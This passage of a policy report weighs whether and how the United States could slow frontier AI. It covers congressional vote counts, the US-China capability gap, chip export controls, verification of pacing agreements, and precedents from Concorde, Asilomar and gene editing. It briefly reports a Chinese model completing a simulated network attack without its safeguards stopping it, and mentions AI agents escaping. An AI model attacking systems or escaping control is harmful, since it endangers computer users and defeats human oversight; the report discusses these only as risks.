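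Trump's views would matter even after a bill passed, because the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts all rely on the Commerce Department, led by a secretary whom the president can dismiss at will. Unless Congress found a way to insulate the regulator, his appointees would decide what counts as too dangerous until January 2029. A weak regulator could approve everything, and a politicised one could hold up a company that the White House disliked.

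### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, as Lau and colleagues report. The Democrats' Senate total includes independents such as Sanders, and three of the 435 House seats were still missing from the count.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
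|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These figures assume that every member votes. An override takes two-thirds of those voting, so absences lower the number needed. If five Republican senators were absent, 64 votes would be enough, and Democrats would need only eight of the remaining Republicans. Ending debate would still take 60 votes. If Democrats took all three missing House seats, they would need 28 Republicans for an override there instead of 31.

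Winning over four Republican senators looks possible. Hawley has sponsored a bill to require testing before release. Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But he could support a law on catastrophic risk without supporting a delay, and a bill written to win his vote might require only disclosure.

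Overriding a veto is far harder, because it would take the votes of a quarter of Republican senators and roughly 18 percent of House Republicans. Five House Republicans have sponsored or cosponsored the July FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act or the SAFE AI Act. Even if all five returned in January and voted to override, supporters would need another 26 House Republicans.

Democrats could use their majority to abolish the 60-vote rule, but the president could still veto a bill. Attaching AI rules to a bill he needs might help against a veto. Members of both parties have been trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, and in January 2021 Congress overrode Trump's veto of an earlier defence bill. Trump could also let a bill become law without his signature, which happens after ten days, not counting Sundays, if Congress is still in session. He might choose that if he didn't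 want to defend AI companies or disown his earlier remarks.

All of this assumes Democrats vote together. If five Democratic senators refused to support anything weaker than a ban, the others would need nine Republicans to end debate. Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

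### What voters have asked for

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll, apparently the NBC poll that Lau and colleagues mention, in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combines AI and data centres, a voter worried about electricity bills would give the same answer as one worried about human extinction. It also measures how much voters cared, but not what they wanted done.

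Voters were clearer about data centres, which they opposed in about 40 local ballot measures. Those measures would restrict construction in particular places, where residents worry about power, water and pollution. Enough of these measures could slow frontier AI by making computing power scarcer, but developers can also build elsewhere.

Polls about AI itself are more relevant, though their wording also matters. In 2025, Gallup asked adults whether they wanted safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 80 percent did. The Future of Life Institute asked about superintelligence, and 64 percent wanted it delayed, which would not require them to give up any product they use now. Hashim and his colleagues also report a poll, commissioned for their own publication, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. None of these polls offered a choice between specific policies,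 such as a 90-day wait and approval before release, which is the kind of choice legislators face.

Concern on this scale has begun to change what politicians propose. William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat who campaigned against local data centres, won a House seat after calling for a pause in AI development. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Joining commits them to very little, since the caucus aims to curb AI's dangers while preserving American leadership.

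But a legislator can satisfy a worried voter with a hearing, a statement or a bill that never leaves committee. The companies affected know which AI bills a senator helped to block, but voters rarely do. Under Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate until January 2025 and will lead it again, bills on election deepfakes and high-risk AI systems failed despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame his decision to hold nine AI forums in private, which left the public with little understanding of the proposals. Schumer blames Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

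Near-unanimous support in one chamber may not be enough to pass a bill. On 16 September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who pays for the grid upgrades that large data centres need, which is one of the AI issues that bother voters most. The bill would only have directed state regulators to consider making the data centres pay. Senate Democrats then blocked it on a vote of 57 to 43, three short of the 60 needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

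## Whether one country can slow down alone

If Congress passed a law to slow frontier AI, the law would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the first Chinese model to top a widely watched coding leaderboard. David Sacks argued that the United States therefore should not slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

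This rivalry argument has three premises:

1. China would not match an American slowdown.
2. China would then catch up with the United States.
3. Losing the lead would do more harm than the extra safety work would prevent.

The argument fails if any one of them is false, although a legislator might still oppose a slowdown for other reasons.

### China's response to the September calls

In his September essay, Amodei said that global pacing would require China's cooperation. But he also said that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous and that the United States should keep its chip controls. Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold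 War playbook" for containing China.

The suspicion that Amodei's plan is meant only to hold back China has some basis, since he asks China to slow down and accept staying behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's computing power. But Amodei would limit American companies first, which makes that motive less likely.

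In *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White takes Guo's remarks to mean that China has no plans to slow down, but the quoted words criticise confrontation and don't mention speed. Other Chinese officials see dangers in AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, and Xi Jinping said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control.

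China would plausibly carry on if the United States slowed down on AI, but this is untested. The United States has not offered to slow down, so China has not had to say whether it would do the same. Before meeting Xi in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Hindustan Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). Afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

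### The size of the American lead

Trump put the American lead at a year or more, but most measurements show a shorter one. CAISI (2026) compared AI models' abilities using their results on tasks of varying difficulty. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and late 2025. It also found that open-weight models from all countries have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six.

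| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV | Leading open-weight and closed models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
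| thezvi | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier, July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Trump | China and the United States, September 2026 | At least 12 months |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was only about two months behind. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern more widely, with a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can train their models on material that resembles public tests, so the private results are probably more reliable. All these figures describe released models, and the gap between the companies' unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

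The gap is also wider in some skills than others. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could exploit 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it. A model behind the frontier can therefore still be dangerous, and slowing American developers would not reduce that danger.

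Suppose American developers lead Chinese developers by seven months. If American developers halved their rate of progress and Chinese developers kept theirs, China would catch up in 14 months. It would take longer than that because Chinese progress depends partly on American models. If Chinese developers lost half as much speed as American ones, catching up would take 28 months. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. thezvi thinks distillation clearly contributed to Kimi K3's success but doesn't come close to explaining all of it.

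A delay that applied only to release could lengthen America's lead in capability, because American companies would keep using their newest models for research while Chinese developers waited to distil them, though the companies would lose some customers to cheaper Chinese models. The claim that China would catch up is therefore a much stronger objection to limits on training and internal use than to limits on sale.

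### What the lead is worth

Slowing down makes sense for a country if

fall in chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe > rise in chance of losing the lead × cost of losing it.

If a legislator thinks losing control of AI would be five times as bad as falling behind China, a delay that cuts the chance of losing control by 2 percentage points is worthwhile if it raises the chance of falling behind by no more than 10 points. If the legislator thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, the limit is 2 points. The case for delay is weaker if Chinese developers would be less careful with the most powerful models, because falling behind would then also make losing control more likely.

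One reply to the rivalry argument is that a lead is valuable because the leading country can use some of it for safety. A seven-month lead would cover two 90-day waits of the kind Amodei proposes, with about a month left, or fifteen 14-day waits like the one Anthropic has adopted. The waits should use up less of the lead than this, since work with older models would continue. But seven months is too short for the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei hopes for, which would require a longer lead or China's participation.

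### Using export controls to keep the lead

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented them in other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, sold Chinese customers computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

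That month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule intended to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the controls (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit also applies to linked data centres that share work, and to chips already installed abroad if their owners start renting out more than that amount to a Chinese company.

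The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for large training runs, 750 of them would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53. So if companies obey the rule, nobody in China can rent enough unlicensed computing power at one site for a training run of that size.

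Export controls do not stop distillation, however, or affect models that people have already downloaded. DW (2026) reports that Chinese companies responded to the chip restrictions by focusing on open models built with "good enough" technology. The controls date from 2022, and AISI's figures show the gap narrowing since 2025, although it might have narrowed faster without the controls.

The controls also make an agreement with China harder to reach. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions related to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. A government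 that wants both chip controls and a pacing agreement may have to compromise on one to get the other.

### What inspectors would have to detect

An agreement to slow down would need a way for each country to check that the other was complying. Large training runs are the easiest to find. At the rate above, 25,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. They would use roughly 35 megawatts, as much as a small city, so satellite images and electricity records could help inspectors locate them. But developers can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same from outside either way.

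In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how companies train AI models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the company would keep records of how it had trained that model. Inspectors could take a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to see whether the snapshots matched the records. They would also need to track chips from the factory onwards, because a country could otherwise hide a data centre full of unregistered chips.

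Other activities are harder to detect. Post-training can use much less computing power than pretraining, and a model designing its successor may look from outside like a model writing ordinary software. Limits on internal use would probably require inspectors inside the companies. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pacing, but neither government is likely to admit the other's inspectors to its leading laboratories. If training became three times as efficient, a violator would have to hide only about 8,000 chips instead of 25,000.

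Inspection doesn't have to be perfect, though, if the country that follows the rules starts with a lead. Suppose both countries agree to halve their rate of progress and China secretly continues at full speed. If inspectors notice after three months, the American lead will have fallen from seven months to five and a half. If the United States cheats instead, its lead grows to eight and a half months. Because China is behind, it has more reason to insist on strict verification.

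### What governments have committed to

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to slow down. In May 2026 they agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). At the September summit in Washington they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold the next talks on the technology's risks and benefits by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

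A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it would not prevent the escape. Trump also said he did not want to share much, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up". When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

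Before the UN General Assembly in September, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. China and the United States did not endorse the idea, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not sign up either, but offered Britain as an "honest broker". Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" (LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

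Burnham became more specific on 30 November. He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, after a year in which Britain leads the group. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four principles:

- People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
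- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks.
- AI must benefit the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of the four is a limit on speed, although the first could become one if governments refused to let companies build systems that nobody knew how to control. Burnham was reacting partly to a letter from AISI. AISI was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, 2026). Amodei supports Burnham's proposal, and AISI plans to publish draft standards for frontier companies (Lianhe Zaobao's *英首相拟推动全球AI监管机制 Anthropic表示支持*).

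Britain has expertise to offer. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that AISI's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. But AISI has less power over AI companies. White reports that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing.

| Government | Commitments so far | Position on slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Talks and an incident channel with China; humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Trump opposes it |
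| China | The same, by Bessent's account of the military promise | No commitment; Xi wants AI kept under human control |
| Britain | To put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and publish draft standards | Seeks human control and outside checks, but no speed limit |
| More than 20 mostly European countries | To support binding safety measures | No agreed limit yet |

### The supersonic airliner

The United States has withdrawn from a technology race before. In the 1960s Britain and France were jointly building Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound, and the Soviet Union was building the Tupolev Tu-144. The American government was paying most of the cost of developing a larger and faster Boeing aircraft. Supporters of the Boeing project warned that without it the country would lose jobs, exports and its lead in aviation.

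Opponents had environmental and economic objections. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a loud boom along the ground beneath its path. When the government produced more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in 1964 to test public reaction, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. Critics also worried about noise near airports and damage to the ozone layer from exhaust. Senator William Proxmire, who led the opposition, asked why taxpayers should finance an aircraft that would serve wealthy travellers and that private investors would not fund.

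In March 1971 the House voted 217 to 203 to end the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. In May the House voted 201 to 197 to revive the programme, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37.

The rival programs continued, and Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Only 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, both then state-owned. Other airlines had given up their options to buy it. British Airways eventually made an operating profit on its Concorde flights, but the British and French governments never recovered the development costs, and the aircraft retired in 2003. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Boeing kept selling slower aircraft worldwide, including the 747.

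So the rivals kept going and took the technical lead, as supporters of the American aircraft had predicted. But the lead turned out to be worth very little, partly because of American policy. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land, which ruled out supersonic routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Higher fuel prices and Concorde's small cabin also made the lead less valuable.

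The ban lasted more than half a century. In June 2025 Trump ordered the agency to replace it with noise standards. A few months earlier, the American company Boom Supersonic had flown a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. The 1973 rule limited speed, although the main complaint was noise. A noise limit would have given companies a reason to design quieter aircraft much sooner.

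### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

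The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine producer. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other countries could not force an inspection. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik described the programme to British intelligence in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

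The treaty therefore failed to stop a determined cheat for about twenty years. But American restraint did little visible harm to the United States, which had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and expected little military benefit from biological ones. Countries later negotiated over inspections, but the American government rejected the draft agreement in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could object to inspections on the same grounds.

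### How AI differs

AI already speeds up AI research, so a country that falls behind may find it harder to recover than Boeing would have, since Concorde could not help engineers design its successor. Frontier AI also has many paying customers, and both governments expect military benefits from it, so they would give up more by slowing down than Congress did in 1971 or Nixon did in 1969.

Distance also protects people less from AI than it did from supersonic aircraft. Americans were safe from Concorde's sonic booms once it had to slow down before reaching the coast, but an AI agent that escaped in another country could attack American computers within seconds. A slowdown only in the United States would reduce the danger from American models but not from Chinese ones.

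Verification may be easier than it was for biological weapons. A vaccine plant can hide a weapons laboratory, but frontier training currently needs thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. This advantage applies only to training, because anyone who has a finished model can copy it like any other file.

The United States also has less power to keep out foreign AI than it had to keep out Concorde. It could bar Chinese models from government contracts or large companies, but it could not easily remove them from the computers of people who have already downloaded them. It could use its control over chips as a bargaining tool, much as the 1987 ozone treaty used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. So far it has used that control to stay ahead of China, and has not offered to relax it in return for a verified slowdown.

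## Pauses that scientists imposed on themselves

Scientists have sometimes stopped their own research across borders without a treaty or inspectors, although governments have found it hard to stop research that a rival might continue. In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues throughout the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows, every laboratory did so.

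### The 1974 letter

Biologists were the first to raise concerns about genetic engineering. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, during most of the controversy that followed. By 1973 a new enzyme had made joining DNA much easier. Biologists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge.

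*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), the committee's letter, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria an antibiotic resistance or toxin-making ability they lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria or other viruses. The letter asked scientists who wanted to use other animal DNA only to weigh their plans carefully.

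The deferral would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. The letter also proposed an international meeting early in 1975, which set a rough date for revisiting the question. Its signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to develop the technique, so some of the scientists with the most to lose were among the first to stop. The voluntary moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and Cook-Deegan also knows of no violation, according to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret breach is possible, but scientists had little reason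 to cheat because they could get credit for a forbidden experiment only by publishing it.

### The conference at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose whom to invite. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

The scientists disagreed on many points. On the second day, James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for ending the moratorium without adopting the strict rules that one working group had proposed. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, pressed for a second safeguard in addition to secure laboratories, using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside. That evening and the next morning, some participants were already designing these microbes.

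On the third evening, lawyers explained what might happen if somebody fell ill. One suggested that the secretary of labor might end up having the final say on the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the rules themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved it just before lunch on the last day. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against it.

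The statement ended the seven-month voluntary pause and replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and ruled out a few altogether. An NIH committee adopted it the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory security, the highest of which required airlocks and protective clothing. NIH could cut off the grants of anyone who broke the rules.

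Scientists occasionally broke the guidelines. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier. Cook-Deegan calls the original breach inadvertent, but a court was later examining what the researchers did after they learned of it. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, deliberately put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He had to resign as head of his department and lost several grants.

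### Cambridge and Congress

On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory at the third security level. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had warned that something might crawl out of it, "such as a Frankenstein". On 7 July 1976 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at the two highest levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. This stopped experiments that the scientists' own rules allowed. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

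The council asked a board of residents, including a nurse and a former councillor, to study the matter. In February 1977 it accepted the board's advice and let the research resume under the NIH guidelines, with additions such as a written safety manual for each institution. Time's *Doomsday* described the city's rules as only slightly stricter than the federal ones. The residents' conclusion is some evidence that the scientists had not simply written rules to suit themselves. The ordinance didn't keep businesses away either. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened a laboratory in Cambridge in 1982.

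Congress came close to legislating. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy" and "making it in private". Cook-Deegan recalls that people at a National Academy of Sciences public forum in March 1977 assumed a federal law would pass and argued about what it would contain. Members introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The proposals ranged from licences for laboratories to a total moratorium pending a risk assessment. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes a milder House bill that would have extended the NIH safety requirements to private laboratories for two years.

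None of the bills became law. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that two major bills, one in each chamber, got through committee in 1977 and 1978 but never reached the floor. Members disagreed about how strict the rules should be and whether cities could set stricter ones. Universities lobbied hard on the question of local rules. Harvard wanted federal law to override them, and it withdrew its support for one bill when an amendment weakened the override, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

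The evidence was also changing, and some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm now believed the work was safe. Legislators who had been responding to scientists' fears lost much of their case as a result. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* describes an intensive effort by these same scientists to block the strictest parts of Kennedy's bill.

NIH eased many of the guidelines' requirements in December 1978, and by July 1981 the committee had exempted most research with the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which scientists used in about 80 percent of experiments. Fredrickson had wanted guidelines rather than a law because officials could revise them more easily.

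### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

The guidelines applied to institutions that took federal research money, which most companies did not. The National Library of Medicine writes that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply, but documents from the time contradict this. One of them, *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, says that the government had no statutory authority to require compliance. Most companies chose to follow the guidelines, and in 1981 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that any had broken them. Although NIH had made at least one inspection of a company, it could not impose penalties, so it would not necessarily have discovered a breach.

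Companies had several reasons to comply. Cook-Deegan thinks that researchers, including those with private funding, were at first worried about the hazards and later realised that a breach could turn the public against the whole field. Compliance also weakened the argument for a law. The government offered faster processing of patent applications to inventors who certified that they complied. Many of the people involved were university scientists who already worked under the rules, including Boyer, who co-founded Genentech in 1976.

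Compliance was also becoming easier as NIH relaxed the rules, and Genentech had little to gain from breaking them. In 1978 it produced human insulin using genes that chemists had built from scratch, which the guidelines restricted less than genes taken from human cells, and the drug went on sale in the early 1980s.

In May 1979 the NIH committee voted 9 to 6, with six abstentions, to support making compliance mandatory for institutions without NIH money, but the health secretary, Joseph Califano, kept it voluntary. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because companies got a stamp of approval from people who had no power to refuse it.

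### Self-government or a closed circle

Admirers of Asilomar point out that scientists disclosed a possible danger before it had hurt anyone and paused their own experiments while they studied it. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that the outcome was reasonable. It also noted that scientists had accepted the burden of proof, since NIH could relax a rule only if the change presented "no significant risk to health or the environment". This standard is close to the strong version of the precautionary principle, but it did not become a ban because researchers could meet it by containing the experiments and testing whether the laboratory bacteria survived in the gut.

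Critics objected to who took part. Time reported that one compared the scientists to arsonists who had formed a fire brigade. Activists at Asilomar distributed an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the technology alone, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. The historian Susan Wright has argued that by treating the problem as a technical one, the organisers ensured that technical experts would solve it. Her argument fits how the process began. The committee that wrote the first guidelines had only one member who was not a scientist, and its job was to make the research safe, not to consider whether it should happen. NIH was also responsible for regulating a field that it existed to promote.

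The claim that scientists kept legislators out is less convincing. Kennedy held a hearing within two months of Asilomar, four congressional committees held extensive hearings in 1977, and Congress could have passed any of the bills. But the scientists acted first. By the time legislators were ready to act, working rules already existed, and members who doubted the need for a law could point to them.

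In December 1978 Califano added 14 members to the NIH committee, six of them not biologists, and the public gained a right to comment on changes before NIH made them. Fredrickson had reservations but came to think that the lay members had reduced the political conflict. Much of the relaxation therefore took place under a more representative committee than the one that had imposed the restrictions.

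Others think the scientists overreacted. The biologist Alexander Rich estimated that laboratories had done between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments without causing even a minor illness, according to the National Academies. In a 1977 interview that Distillations quotes, Berg himself said the pause had been right "in that time and place" but that he did not know whether he would do it again. Fredrickson argues that nobody should use the later safety record to judge a decision made in 1975. He is right about the decision to pause, but the record is still relevant to how long the rules should have lasted, and NIH responded to it within four years.

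### Two pauses in virus research

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on work that might make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. A dispute had broken out over whether journals should publish two such studies in full, and the researchers wanted to give governments time to discuss the risks and benefits. The pause lasted until January 2013, when the researchers said that scientists should resume only where their governments had settled the safety conditions, so those with American funding had to wait longer.

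The second pause came from the government. In the summer of 2014, accidents at federal laboratories potentially exposed dozens of staff to anthrax. That October the White House stopped new funding for research that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in certain ways, and asked scientists with other funding to stop such work voluntarily. The halt affected 21 projects, though NIH later let ten of them go ahead. It ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such proposals individually before funding them. Few proposals went through that review, and critics complained that officials conducted it in private.

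The Covid-19 pandemic, and the argument over whether it began in a laboratory, revived the issue. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Institutions that broke the new rules could lose federal life-science money for up to five years. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for writing the replacement, so the suspension continued without a clear end.

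The White House could easily start both federal pauses because it controlled the funding and needed no vote in Congress. Relying on funding also limited their reach. In 2014 the White House could only ask privately funded laboratories to cooperate, and under the 2025 order officials had to propose ways to close that gap. A bill creating an independent board to review risky research cleared a Senate committee in 2024, but it also focused on federally funded research and did not pass that year.

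### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that a child and the child's descendants inherit the change. American officials had discouraged heritable genetic changes since the 1980s. The NIH committee announced that it would "not at present" consider proposals, wording that let it change its position without a new law. Germany made such alterations a crime. Cook-Deegan preferred the American approach because a criminal ban might also prohibit a future treatment that lawmakers had not foreseen.

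CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise editing tool that researchers introduced in 2012, made the question urgent. In March 2015 one group of scientists, several of them from industry, called for a voluntary moratorium on editing human reproductive cells. They worried about safety and ethics, and that a public outcry would hurt companies developing treatments whose effects are not inherited. Another group, which included Berg and David Baltimore, both veterans of Asilomar, strongly discouraged attempts to produce a gene-edited child. That December an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. The request had no end date, and nobody had the power to enforce it worldwide.

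In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried no serious penalty. Some scientists abroad had known of his plans but not made them public. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

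The 1974 pause had depended on a few laboratories cooperating, and their members mostly knew one another. By 2018 many laboratories and fertility clinics had the skills to edit an embryo. Publication had discouraged cheating in 1974, but it may have encouraged He Jiankui, who expected the births to make him famous. A single violation also caused irreversible harm, because no later agreement could undo the edits in the children.

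In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a fixed-term global moratorium, perhaps five years long, during which governments would promise not to allow edited embryos to become children. Each country could then decide for itself, but only after public notice and debate. Laboratory research that did not lead to a pregnancy could continue. Governments did not adopt the plan, but many had no need to. A 2020 survey found that 75 countries already prohibited the practice and none explicitly permitted it.

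Since December 2015, the US Congress has attached a clause to the annual spending bill that stops the Food and Drug Administration from accepting applications for trials involving heritable edits. No such trial can legally begin without the agency's consent. The clause has survived partly because members do not have to pass it on its own, and a president would have to veto the whole spending bill to remove it. But it is formally a one-year moratorium, which lapses unless Congress renews it.

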